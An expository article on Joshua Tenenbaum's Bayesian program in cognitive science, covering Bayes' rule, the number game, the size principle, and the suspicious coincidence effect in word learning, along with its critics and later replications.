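# Joshua Tenenbaum's Bayesian Program for Reverse-Engineering Human Cognition

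## The problem of learning from few examples, and Tenenbaum's method

Joshua Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who builds mathematical models of how people learn. Since the late 1990s, he and his collaborators have mainly tried to explain how people, including small children, draw conclusions that go far beyond the evidence they have seen and are usually about right. He proposes that the mind holds a structured set of possible answers and weighs them by the rules of probability. Researchers call models based on this idea Bayesian because their central rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman.

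When an adult says "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs past, a child learning English has to work out what the word means. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) lists some of the candidates: all dogs, only Dalmatians, all mammals, all animals, Max alone, spotted things, or running things. Odder meanings also fit, such as every dog except Labradors, every dog plus the Lone Ranger's horse, the front half of a dog, or anything that is a dog if first seen before next Monday and a cat if first seen later. The philosopher W. V. Quine made this difficulty famous in 1960, yet children of two or three cope with it daily.

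Max fits every meaning on the list, so seeing him rules out only other meanings, such as "cat" or "terrier", and logic alone gives no reason to choose among those that remain. A poodle as a second example would rule out "Dalmatian", but no number of dogs can rule out "animal", because every dog is an animal. A correction such as "no, that one is a cat" could rule it out, but children learn words without being systematically corrected. No observation made before Monday can rule out the Monday meaning.

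Learning from few examples is an instance of what philosophers call the problem of induction, the question of how a finite set of observations can support a conclusion that goes beyond them. *How to Grow a Mind* (Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues, 2011), a review article in *Science* that set out the whole program, traces the problem from Plato through Hume to the twentieth century. It adopts the traditional answer in outline, which is that if the conclusion contains more than the data, the learner must have supplied the difference from prior knowledge. Psychologists call this knowledge constraints, machine-learning researchers call it inductive bias, and statisticians call it priors.

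That answer only names what is missing. Developmental psychologists had already suggested that children expect a new noun to name a whole object, and to name a kind in a taxonomy. Those expectations rule out front halves and the Lone Ranger's horse, but not Dalmatians, dogs, mammals or animals. Adding a preference for the basic level, the middle level of a taxonomy at which people usually name things, helps the child learn "dog" but makes "Dalmatian" and "animal" harder to learn. As Xu and Tenenbaum point out, nobody had given a precise account of how such expectations should combine with one another and with the examples. Tenenbaum's method is an attempt to give one.

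### Reverse-engineering the mind

The approach goes back to Tenenbaum's MIT doctoral thesis, *A Bayesian framework for concept learning* (1999), written under Whitman Richards. He was an assistant professor at Stanford from 1999 to 2002, according to the biography published with his 2010 lecture *How to Grow a Mind*, and then returned to MIT. Two early collaborators shaped his later work. Tom Griffiths, a doctoral student at Stanford during Tenenbaum's time there and now a professor at Princeton, worked with him on generalization and causal learning. Fei Xu, then at Northeastern University, brought in the study of children. Tenenbaum and Xu applied the theory from his thesis to word learning in an earlier paper also called *Word learning as Bayesian inference*.

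Tenenbaum describes the work as reverse-engineering. Someone can study an unfamiliar machine by guessing its purpose, working out how a good machine for that purpose would behave, and checking whether this one behaves that way. To study the mind, the researcher specifies the problem a learner faces and the information the learner has, and derives the best possible solution mathematically. The researcher then gives people the same problem in an experiment and compares their answers with the derived ones. If they match closely, the researcher can explain people's answers as good solutions to the problem. A poor match is harder to interpret. People may be solving the problem badly, or the researcher may have misjudged the problem or the knowledge people bring to it. A researcher who adjusts those assumptions after every failure will eventually get a good fit, so a good fit is persuasive only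 if the assumptions have support independent of the data they are meant to explain.

The vision scientist David Marr supplied the vocabulary for this style of explanation in his book *Vision* (1982), where he separated three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. For a cash register, the computational level covers what the register does, which is add prices, and why addition is the right operation, which is that a customer owes the same sum whatever the order of the goods. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and carries digits, and the implementation level covers its gears or transistors. It is easy to overlook why the operation suits the task, but *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2022) argues that this is a distinct part of the explanation, alongside the description of what the system computes.

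In 1990, the psychologist John Anderson turned a similar idea into a research method called rational analysis, in which researchers predict behavior from the best solution to the problem the mind faces. He applied it to memory, categorization, causal learning and problem solving. Tenenbaum's group adopted the strategy. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010) call it "function-first" and contrast it with the "mechanism-first" strategy of many connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple neuron-like units and ask what such networks can do.

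Tenenbaum and his co-authors describe human inference as "rational", but they expect Bayesian behavior only in tasks for which biology has had time and cause to produce good mechanisms. Many of their examples are rapid and unconscious, such as perception and the understanding of speech. A child can likewise work out what "dog" means without calculating probabilities explicitly. In 1972 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that people who judge probabilities explicitly depart from probability theory in systematic ways, for instance by neglecting how common something was to begin with. Tenenbaum and his co-authors do not dispute such results. They reply that working with probabilities as numbers is a recent cultural invention that few people master.

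The models also leave open what happens in the learner's brain. *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2010) places the basic analysis at Marr's computational level, which concerns the logic of the inference and not the mental steps. Exact calculation over a large set of hypotheses would take too long, so a brain could at best approximate it. Researchers disputed whether a theory that leaves the steps open can explain learning, particularly word learning. Restricting the models to tasks that the mind does well is also risky, because a defender can always explain a failed prediction by saying that evolution never equipped people for that task.

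### Bayes' rule and its vocabulary

A Bayesian model needs a hypothesis space, the set of candidate answers that the learner considers. Each hypothesis has a prior, the probability that the learner gives it before seeing the examples. It also has a likelihood, the probability of seeing these examples if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the examples. For a hypothesis h and data d:

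P(h | d) = (P(d | h) × P(h)) / (sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′ in the space)

The vertical bar means "given". The numerator is the likelihood times the prior. The denominator is the sum of that product over all the hypotheses, which makes the posteriors sum to one.

Tenenbaum and colleagues illustrate the rule with a man called John who has a cough. Suppose he has exactly one of a cold, a stomach upset or lung disease. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

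| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a cough | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.77 |
| Stomach upset | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.115 |
| Lung disease | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.115 |

The products add up to 0.39, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Lung disease predicts the cough best, but it is rare. A stomach upset is common, with nine times the prior of lung disease, but it seldom causes a cough. Its likelihood is one-ninth that of lung disease, so the two posteriors are equal. The cold has the highest posterior because it is both common and likely to cause a cough. If John then developed a fever, these posteriors would become the priors for a second calculation.

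Perfors and colleagues compare belief to a fixed mass that data move around the hypothesis space. When lung disease's share rises from 5 to 11.5 percent, the combined share of the other hypotheses falls by the same amount. A hypothesis outside the space gets no share, so if John has asthma and the space doesn't include it, the learner can't infer it from any amount of data. A Bayesian model's explanation therefore depends heavily on the hypothesis space, which the modeler usually chooses.

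For the word "dog", the hypotheses are sets of things the word might cover. The prior can be low for an unnatural set, such as all dogs except Labradors. The likelihood measures how probable it is that the child would meet these particular examples if the word had that meaning. Three Dalmatians in a row would be an odd coincidence if "dog" meant "animal". The size principle makes this intuition exact. Under suitable assumptions, smaller hypotheses that fit the examples become more probable relative to larger ones as examples accumulate.

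The learner can use a word without settling on a single meaning. Tenenbaum made hypothesis averaging the third component of his framework, alongside the prior and the likelihood. To judge a new item, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it. Suppose that after seeing Max the child gives a posterior of 0.5 to "dogs", 0.3 to "Dalmatians" and 0.2 to "animals". Another Dalmatian falls under all three, so the word applies to it with probability 1. A poodle falls under "dogs" and "animals", which gives 0.7. A cat falls only under "animals", which gives 0.2. Judgments are graded while the posterior is spread over several hypotheses, and they become a yes-or-no rule once one hypothesis has nearly all of it.

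### Where the knowledge comes from

Bayes' rule specifies how to combine prior knowledge with data, but it does not supply that knowledge. Tenenbaum and colleagues therefore organize the program around three questions: how abstract knowledge guides learning from sparse data, what forms that knowledge takes in different domains, and how people acquire it. Examples of abstract knowledge include the assumptions that animals fall into nested kinds and that diseases cause symptoms rather than the other way around.

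Such assumptions can greatly reduce the number of possibilities a learner has to consider. Ten objects form 1,024 different sets, each a possible meaning for a new word. If the learner arranges the objects in a tree that splits in two at every branching point, and considers only the groups below those points, nine candidates remain. Tenenbaum and colleagues estimate that sixteen medical conditions allow roughly 10^46 different networks of cause and effect. A learner who knows which conditions are diseases and which are symptoms, and expects only diseases to cause symptoms, has about 10^18 left to consider. Having fewer candidates allows better guesses from little data, provided that the truth is among them or close to one of them. A tree suits biological species but not the positions of cities, which need a two-dimensional map.

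Tenenbaum and colleagues take a position between two older camps on where this knowledge comes from. Nativists held that people have richly structured knowledge and that the structure is innate. Connectionists held that people learn what they know, but represented it as numerical connection strengths that only approximate a tree or a causal diagram. Tenenbaum and colleagues want to explain how knowledge can be both structured and learned. They propose hierarchical Bayesian models, which learn specific hypotheses and the general knowledge behind them at the same time. They regard this combination of structure and learning as perhaps the most distinctive feature of their approach, and also as the main target of its critics.

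The program now has a textbook of some 650 pages, *Bayesian Models of Cognition: Reverse Engineering the Mind* (Griffiths, Chater and Tenenbaum, 2024). According to one reader's page-by-page *Notes on the Bayesian Models of Cognition*, the opening chapter expands the agenda to include how people use their models of the world to decide and act, how a mind with limited resources can do the computation, and how a brain could physically carry it out. The same notes record a concession that the Bayesian approach by itself may not be a falsifiable theory, and works better as a framework for generating theories that are. If so, no single experiment can confirm or refute the approach, and the evidence has to come from particular models of particular tasks.

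Tenenbaum's latest account of his aims, the *Dædalus* essay *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026), gives artificial intelligence a larger place. He still treats thinking as approximate probabilistic inference, but he now stresses world models, which are internal models of one's surroundings that a person can run forward to predict what an action would do. He doubts that training ever larger language models is the best route to understanding the mind or to building machines with humanlike intelligence. He proposes instead that probabilistic programs do the reasoning. These are computer programs that describe uncertain situations and support Bayesian inference about them. The language model would only translate ordinary language into such programs.

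In one test, people read descriptions of stacks of red and yellow blocks on a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model turned each description into code for a physical simulation. By averaging a few simulations, Tenenbaum and three colleagues predicted people's judgments almost as well as an earlier model had predicted judgments about pictures of such scenes.

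Tenenbaum offers AI builders the prospect of systems that reason coherently with far less data, computation and energy. He does not want to build artificial people. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, a profile from a fellowship program that funds him, he draws a comparison with aerodynamics, which lets engineers build planes, rockets and balloons instead of large birds. The case against relying on language models alone is weaker than the essay suggests. Its examples of their failures date from 2024 and 2025. In one, a model earned a perfect score on a hard high-school mathematics contest but missed more than a quarter of the questions on a contest for third and fourth graders. Newer models have replaced those systems, and old failures are poor evidence about what further training can achieve. The argument from efficiency does not depend on these failures, but so far it rests on small prototypes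 that Tenenbaum himself calls preliminary. He also names a problem his program has not yet solved. Nobody writes a child's world model by hand, but scientists wrote at least part of the world model in every domain where the program's models closely predict human reasoning.

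## Generalizing from examples: the number game

The number game is one of the best-known tests of Tenenbaum's method. It uses whole numbers because adults know a lot about them and a modeler can list much of what they know. A computer program accepts some numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest, following a simple rule such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45". The player sees one or more accepted numbers, chosen at random, and judges which others the program would accept. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (2000), Tenenbaum reported the judgments of eight people. They saw either one or four accepted numbers, then rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 test numbers.

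After seeing only 16, people rated most numbers fairly similarly, but rated those that resembled 16 in some way slightly higher. For example, they rated 8 above 9 and 17 above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave lower ratings to more distant numbers, with ratings below one half for numbers more than about 2 or 3 below the smallest example or above the largest.

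The examples don't logically determine these answers, because 16, 8, 2 and 64 are also all even, all below 80, and consistent with "powers of two except 32". Many psychologists thought people had two separate mechanisms, one for applying rules and one for comparing new items with remembered examples. Tenenbaum wanted to derive both kinds of judgment, and the shift between them, from a single calculation.

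### The hypotheses and the size principle

The model's hypothesis space contains 5,083 sets of numbers. Of these, 5,050 are intervals, one for every run of consecutive numbers between 1 and 100. The numbers in each of the other 33 sets share a mathematical property. These sets include the odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, the multiples and powers of small numbers, and the numbers that end in the same digit.

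Tenenbaum divided the prior probability between the mathematical sets and the intervals with a parameter λ, which he set to 1/2. He divided the first half equally among the mathematical sets, so each has a prior of about 1.5 percent. He divided the other half among the intervals according to their length, using a second parameter, σ, which he set to 10. This makes intervals of about ten numbers more probable than very short or very long ones. Because there are so many intervals, their average prior is only about a hundredth of a percent.

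The likelihood depends on how the examples reached the player. Strong sampling is the assumption that someone drew them at random from the concept itself. If a hypothesis h has |h| members, the chance of drawing any particular member is 1/|h|. For a set X of n independent examples, the likelihood is therefore:

P(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ if h contains every example, and 0 otherwise

This formula makes the size principle exact. The advantage of smaller hypotheses that fit the examples grows exponentially with the number of examples. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, and 50 even numbers up to 100. A single example of 16 therefore favors "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. With the four examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1.

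Neighboring intervals differ much less in size. The interval from 16 to 23 has eight members and the interval from 15 to 24 has ten, so after the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20, the size principle favors the shorter interval by only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1.

Weak sampling is the assumption that the examples were picked independently of the concept and happened to fall inside it. It suits a version of the game in which the player proposes numbers and the program answers yes or no. Every hypothesis that fits the examples then has a likelihood of 1, so examples can rule out hypotheses but cannot change the relative probabilities of those that remain. No matter how many powers of two the player saw, "even numbers" would not become less probable relative to "powers of two".

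Tenenbaum had compared the two assumptions in an earlier experiment, described in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* (1999). Six people saw between 2 and 50 dots on a screen, each standing for a healthy combination of insulin and cholesterol levels, and guessed the rectangle that contained all healthy combinations. They extended the rectangle further beyond the dots when the dots were widely spread, and less far when there were many dots. Strong sampling predicts both effects, while weak sampling predicts that neither the number of dots nor their spread changes the margin. The instructions described the dots as random examples from the rectangle, so the experiment shows that people can use this information, but not that they assume strong sampling when nobody tells them where the examples came from.

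### From odds to judgments

Hypothesis averaging turns these odds into ratings. A reduced version of the model, with five equally probable hypotheses and no intervals, shows how.

| Hypothesis | Members up to 100 | Posterior after 16 | Posterior after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 0.41 | 0.9998 |
| Square numbers | 10 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Multiples of eight | 12 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 0.10 | 0 |
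| Even numbers | 50 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

After 16 alone, the number 32 gets a probability of 0.76, because it belongs to every set except the squares. The number 36 gets 0.39, 20 gets 0.15 and 10 gets 0.05. These graded judgments look like judgments of similarity to 16. After all four examples, 32 is practically certain, while 36, 20 and 10 each fall to 0.0002. The learner now seems to be following a rule, although the calculation is the same. The example 2 ruled out the three hypotheses that don't include it, and the size principle nearly ruled out "even numbers".

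No mathematical set on Tenenbaum's list contains all four of the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20, but many overlapping intervals do. With his settings for the prior, adding up the probabilities of the intervals that contain a number gives about 0.72 for 24, 0.53 for 25, 0.39 for 26 and 0.23 for 28. The probability falls below one half between 25 and 26, or 2 to 3 above the largest example, which is about where people's ratings did.

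The full model's predictions matched the average ratings with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Tenenbaum also tested two reduced models, and both fit worse. Replacing the size principle with weak sampling lowered the fit to 0.74. That model did well after one example, but its judgments did not sharpen after four as people's did. Replacing averaging with a choice of the smallest set that fits the examples lowered the fit to 0.47. That model did well on the powers of two but generalized far too narrowly in the other cases. The ratings came from only eight people, and Tenenbaum treated λ and σ as free parameters. The 0.91 measures how well the model can describe these ratings, which is an easier test than predicting new ones.

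### Shepard's law and Tversky's features

The idea of averaging over possible sets came largely from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who proposed a universal law of generalization in 1987. Across many experiments with people and animals, the tendency to treat a new stimulus like a familiar one falls off roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them. Shepard attributed this pattern to uncertainty. A young robin that has eaten one good worm knows that the worm's color lies within the range of good colors, but does not know where the range ends. The more another color differs from that worm's, the fewer of the possible ranges include it. Averaging over the ranges therefore produces a curve with the same general shape as the one found in experiments.

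Shepard's argument covered one example and one new item, both of them points in a continuous space. In 2001 Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended it to several examples. Shepard had assumed weak sampling, under which further examples within the same range change nothing. People do respond to them. If one healthy patient has a hormone level of 60, a level of 70 may well be healthy too, but it seems less likely once two more healthy patients have levels of 61 and 62. Strong sampling explains why. Let L be the length of the shortest interval that contains n examples. The likelihood of an interval longer by d, relative to that shortest one, is:

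(L / (L + d))ⁿ

This ratio shrinks as examples accumulate and grows when they are more widely spread, so it predicts the pattern in the rectangle experiment.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths also extended the theory to concepts with no natural spatial layout. If 60, 30 and 50 are healthy hormone levels, 47 is more likely than 80 to be healthy too, but if they are examples of a mathematical concept, 80 is more likely than 47 to fit it. Distance along the number line cannot explain both judgments. In the Bayesian model, the learner's hypotheses are intervals for the hormone levels and mathematical sets for the mathematical concept, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

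The extension also connected Shepard's theory to its main rival. Amos Tversky had proposed in 1977 that the similarity of two things depends on the features they share and the features that only one of them has. Tenenbaum and Griffiths treated each hypothesis as a feature, which an object has if the hypothesis includes it. The weight of the feature is its prior times its likelihood. The probability of generalizing from x to y then becomes:

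(weight of features shared by x and y) / (weight of all features of x)

This is a special case of one of Tversky's formulas. It offers an explanation for his finding that similarity can be asymmetric, because features that x has and y lacks reduce the probability of generalizing from x to y but not from y to x. Tversky's theory allowed features to have any weights, but the size principle predicts that, other things being equal, features belonging to fewer objects weigh more. Tenenbaum and Griffiths tested this against people's judgments of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are to one another, and found a correlation of −0.83 between a feature's weight and the number of digits sharing it. The support is modest because the analysis had only eight features.

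The psychologist Dedre Gentner objected that the theory missed important phenomena of comparison. She thought it would be more fruitful to study how comparing things suggests hypotheses than to derive similarity from Bayesian reasoning. The number model is open to this objection because it begins with a complete list of hypotheses. Replying to a group of commentators in *Some specifics about generalization*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) defended the statistical approach as offering something that models of mental representations and processes do not. They had illustrated this in their main article, where they pointed out that Tversky took it as an axiom that both shared and distinctive features matter, whereas the Bayesian analysis gives a reason why they should.

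### How much the modeler chose

Another commentator, the psychologist Michael Lee, worried about how flexible the approach was. In *Extending Bayesian concept learning to deal with representational complexity and adaptation* (Lee, 2001), he called for measures of complexity to constrain hypothesis spaces.

Tenenbaum had independent grounds for his two kinds of hypothesis. Earlier analyses of similarity judgments about the digits 0 to 9 had found groups that shared a mathematical property, such as 2, 4 and 8, and groups of neighbors, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4. He extended both kinds to the numbers up to 100. But the digit data gave him no grounds for assigning 33 mathematical sets the same total prior probability as 5,050 intervals.

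Some of his results depend very little on that decision. The preference of 4,800 to 1 for "powers of two" over "even numbers" is the same for any λ and σ, because the two sets start with equal priors. λ also doesn't affect the gradient after 16, 23, 19 and 20, because only intervals fit those examples. λ matters most after a single example, when mathematical sets and intervals are both plausible.

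The choice of hypotheses matters much more. The set "multiples of ten except 20 and 70" has eight members, while "multiples of ten" has ten. After the examples 60, 80, 10 and 30, the size principle favors the smaller set by 2.4 to 1. People ignore that set, and the model excludes it only because Tenenbaum left it out of the hypotheses. He and Griffiths acknowledged that a large enough difference in priors can always outweigh a difference in size.

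This had become a general dispute about Bayesian models of the mind by 2012, when the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that modelers could adjust priors and likelihoods after seeing the data until almost any behavior looked optimal. One of their examples was an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. A Bayesian model explained it by assuming that people expect slow movement, although the modelers had no direct evidence for that prior. Other researchers then found that fast objects can appear to move even faster at low contrast. Two defenders of the Bayesian account replied that a prior that rises at high speeds could fit that result too. Bowers and Davis also complained that Bayesian modelers seldom compare their models with simpler alternatives.

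In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) answered that a general framework, such as the theory of evolution by natural selection, cannot be refuted directly, though specific models within it can. They also argued that models built from neural networks or symbolic rules involve just as many choices, but these choices are harder to see because modelers do not have to state them as priors and likelihoods. This is a fair answer to the charge that Bayesian models are unusually flexible. Assumptions chosen to fit the data still need independent support, however, and Griffiths and colleagues agreed that modelers should test new predictions.

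In 2013 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis added that researchers may report the tasks on which people look rational and neglect similar tasks on which they do not. A model based on Newtonian physics with some perceptual error closely matched people's judgments about whether towers of blocks would fall. When Marcus and Davis applied it to balance beams, which involve the same physics, it predicted that people would always answer correctly, but children and many adults make systematic mistakes.

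Marcus and Davis also examined a study in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to guess the length of a poem from the line number of a friend's favorite line. The model assumed that every line was equally likely to be the favorite, a form of strong sampling. Marcus and Davis found that published favorites were usually the first or last lines of poems, and a model using the actual distribution made very different predictions. The size principle follows from random sampling, so it isn't justified in settings where evidence suggests that sampling isn't random. The number game avoids this problem because participants are told that the examples are random.

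Goodman, Frank and colleagues, including Griffiths and Tenenbaum, defended the models in *Relevant and Robust* (2015). In *Still searching for principles* (2015), Marcus and Davis conceded that work on how speakers choose words had consistently used a single rule for turning probabilities into responses. But they said that models of other tasks used different rules. Some picked the most probable answer, some the median, and others gave answers in proportion to their probability. Marcus and Davis saw no principle for deciding which rule applied where. Tenenbaum's number experiment needed no such rule, because people rated probabilities directly.

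### Larger tests and hypotheses from a language model

The best test of a flexible model is whether it predicts judgments that weren't used to build it. Eight people's ratings of a few sets allowed only a weak test. In 2016 Bigelow and Piantadosi published a much larger collection of yes-or-no judgments, covering 255 sets of examples. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) used 178 of those sets to adjust several models and kept 51 for a final test.

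On the 51 test sets, Tenenbaum's model with its original settings had a correlation of 0.66 with the proportion of people who answered yes. The squared correlation, about 0.44, was well below the 0.91 from the first experiment, although the two experiments differed in their examples and in how people responded. Lake and colleagues then fitted a separate prior to the data for each of 5,084 hypotheses, but the correlation rose only to 0.67. Bowers and Davis had warned that adjustable priors could accommodate almost anything, but here thousands of them barely improved predictions for new sets. The model is falsifiable in this sense, and the test exposed errors in it.

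The team obtained better predictions by training a neural network on 100,000 artificial games generated by the Bayesian model, until its answers nearly matched the model's, and then training it further on human judgments. Its correlation on the test sets was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a network trained only on the human judgments. The further training also exposed errors in the original model. After 66 and 78, Tenenbaum's model gives "multiples of six" a posterior of 0.53, but people mostly miss that rule or find it unconvincing. The adjusted network relied much more on whether numbers were odd or even and on their last digit. People seem to favor properties they can see at a glance, and the original model has no way to represent the effort of noticing a property.

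In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), Kevin Ellis, a computer scientist at Cornell, addressed Gentner's question of where hypotheses come from. Ellis replaced Tenenbaum's fixed list of hypotheses with suggestions from a language model. The model takes the examples and generates rules in English, such as "powers of two", then translates each rule into a short program that finds the numbers from 1 to 100 that fit it. The rest of the calculation is close to Tenenbaum's. The likelihood follows the size principle, with a small allowance for stray examples, and hypothesis averaging gives the final judgment.

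With 50 to 100 proposed rules, this model closely matched the average ratings of Tenenbaum's eight participants. Ellis suggests that one person might need to consider only a couple of dozen rules, which is far more plausible than weighing 5,000. Proposing rules without looking at the examples gave a poor fit, because there are too many possible rules to find good ones by chance. The close match also required tuning the prior on human ratings, although Ellis always left out the rating he was trying to predict. His method removes the need to write the list of rules by hand, but it still has to learn from people which rules they find natural.

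Ellis also asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, to judge the numbers directly, and its answers differed markedly from people's. The examples alone do not settle whether 30 belongs with 60, so GPT-4's answers were not necessarily wrong. Newer systems may behave differently. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) revisited the comparison and modeled the game with Tenenbaum's original components, including rules, intervals, the size principle and hypothesis averaging. Ellis limited his own account to abstract concepts that people can easily put into words, such as "prime numbers less than 30", and left out concepts tied to perception, such as "dog".

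## Learning the meaning of a new word

Xu and Tenenbaum applied the calculation from the number game to word learning, although a child who hears the word "dog" for the first time does not know how many dogs exist or how the speaker chose what to name. In the number game, the player can count the even numbers up to 100 and knows that the examples are random.

If an adult calls a Dalmatian a "fep", the word could easily mean "dog", but "Dalmatian" seems more likely once the adult has used it for two more Dalmatians. Xu and Tenenbaum argued that the two leading accounts of word learning could not explain this change in interpretation.

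According to hypothesis elimination, learners start with a set of possible meanings and discard those that don't fit the examples. But every meaning in the taxonomy that fits one Dalmatian also fits three, so the extra examples eliminate nothing. A defender could say that learners prefer the basic level after one example and the narrowest meaning after several. Xu and Tenenbaum objected that this adds a separate rule for each case.

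In the other account, associative learning, learners strengthen links between a word and the features that accompany it. Spots accompany "fep" every time, but so do the features that all dogs share. Both correlations are 100 percent after one example and remain so after three, so they give the learner no reason to prefer "Dalmatian" over "dog".

Xu and Tenenbaum used the size principle to predict that people would extend a new word more narrowly after three similar examples than after one. If "fep" meant "dog", for example, it would be a coincidence for the first three feps to all be Dalmatians. Researchers now call this narrowing the suspicious coincidence effect.

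### From odds to similarity ratings

Suppose, for illustration, that dogs are ten times as numerous as Dalmatians, and that the prior odds favor "dog" over "Dalmatian" by 20 to 1 because "dog" is the basic-level meaning. Under strong sampling, the size principle multiplies the odds in favor of "Dalmatian" by ten with each example. If these are the only two possible meanings, the probability that a poodle is a fep, shown in the last column, equals the probability that "fep" means "dog".

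| Dalmatians called "fep" | Odds | Probability that a poodle is a fep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 for "dog" | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 for "dog" | 0.67 |
| 2 | 5 to 1 for "Dalmatian" | 0.17 |
| 3 | 50 to 1 for "Dalmatian" | 0.02 |

Another example can broaden a word's likely meaning instead of narrowing it. If the second fep were a terrier, it would rule out "Dalmatian" as the meaning, and the probability that a poodle is a fep would rise from 0.67 to 1.

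The real model needed a list of meanings and a size for each. Xu and Tenenbaum got both from people's ratings of how similar pairs of objects were, on a scale from 1 to 9. A standard clustering procedure joined the most similar objects into small groups, then joined similar groups into larger ones, until everything formed a single tree. Each group became a hypothesis, except two that divided the Dalmatians and the green peppers into finer groups than any word would be used for.

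The average dissimilarity of the objects in a group, which is also the group's height in the tree, stood in for its size. For n examples that all belong to a group h, the likelihood is proportional to:

1 / (height of h + 0.05)ⁿ

The small constant prevents division by zero. The prior of a group is proportional to the height of the next larger group minus the group's own height, which favors groups that stand out from their surroundings. The group of all dogs had a value of 0.131, while a slightly smaller group, roughly the dogs with a lot of white on them, had 0.023. The size principle slightly favors the white dogs, but the prior favors the group of all dogs more strongly.

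This procedure gave the modelers less freedom than Tenenbaum had when he listed number concepts by hand. But the ratings were not fully independent of the behavior they helped to predict. The same adults gave the ratings after the word-learning task and were instructed to base them on the aspects of the objects that had mattered in that task.

### What adults and children chose

In Experiment 1, 22 students at MIT and Stanford helped a puppet called Mr. Frog, who spoke another language, find the objects he wanted. They saw one or three photographs with a new word, then picked the other objects the word applied to from a display of eight animals, eight vegetables and eight vehicles. The animals, for instance, were two Dalmatians, two other dogs and four animals that were not dogs.

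Averaged over the three domains, people who had seen one example, such as a Dalmatian, chose 76 percent of the objects that matched it only at the basic level, such as other kinds of dog. After three examples of the same narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, they chose 16 percent of those objects. They chose other objects of the narrow kind about equally often after one example (96 percent) and after three (95 percent). After three more varied examples, such as three different kinds of dog, they chose 91 percent of the basic-level matches.

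In Experiment 2, children chose freely from 24 toys, and many picked only a few. Experiment 3 used a simpler method with another 36 children aged three and four. The experimenter held up ten objects in turn and asked whether each was, say, a fep. When there was only one example, she named it three times so every child heard the word equally often. Children accepted 40 percent of the basic-level matches after one example and 6 percent after three. If they had only counted how often the word accompanied certain features, the two groups should have answered alike. Evidently they treated three dogs as more evidence than one dog named three times.

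The model's predictions correlated with adults' average choices at r = .89. The model extended words too narrowly after one example, so Xu and Tenenbaum added a basic-level bias, which multiplied the prior probabilities of "dog", "truck" and "pepper" by a number fitted to the data. When this number was 10, the correlation rose to .99. For the children in Experiment 3, the correlation was .91 without the bias and .89 with it. Xu and Tenenbaum suggested that the bias may develop as people learn how others use words.

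These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each covers only twelve averages and most theories would predict that people choose Dalmatians more often than bees. The comparison with other models is more informative. Without the size principle, the model did not narrow its generalizations properly after three examples, and neither did two models based on similarity to the examples or a simple associative network. A model that always chose the narrowest fitting meaning did well after three examples but generalized far too narrowly after one.

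Xu and Tenenbaum also applied the idea to meanings that do not nest inside one another. Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell had earlier shown people an object with an irregular shape, made of an unfamiliar material. People preferred to call it "some blicket", as if the word named the material. When they saw several objects with the same irregular shape, they switched to "a blicket". Xu and Tenenbaum explained this result after the fact, arguing that random pieces of a material would be unlikely to share such a shape.

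### Examples shown one at a time

Xu and Tenenbaum showed participants the three examples together. Outside the laboratory, a child is more likely to see three Dalmatians on different days. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, suspected that the effect came from comparing objects side by side. Seeing three green peppers together, for example, might draw attention to a dark patch they all have near the stem. People who noticed the patch would reject peppers without one.

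When the examples were shown side by side, their 19 adults chose 48 percent of the basic-level matches after one example and 11 percent after three, much as Xu and Tenenbaum had found. A second group of 20 saw the three examples one at a time, for a second each, in a repeating cycle. This group showed the reverse effect, choosing 31 percent after one example and 53 percent after three. In a third experiment, six examples shown one at a time did not narrow the meaning either, although the size principle implies that six should narrow it more than three.

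Four years later, Gavin Jenkins and three colleagues reported a different problem in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (2015). They reasoned that children who know more about kinds of dog have a larger number of narrow meanings to choose from, so three similar examples should lead them to narrower conclusions. Instead, the more knowledgeable children extended the words more broadly than both the less knowledgeable children and adults. The Bayesian model did not reproduce this pattern even when its tree came from children's similarity judgments.

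Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the experiments differed in order as well as timing. Xu and Tenenbaum's adults had seen the single examples first, but when Spencer and colleagues showed examples one at a time, they always began with the sets of three or six. Spencer and colleagues had tested this order twice with side-by-side examples and concluded that it did not matter. Yet the difference between one and three examples in those tests was only 8 and 4 percentage points, compared with 38 in their first experiment.

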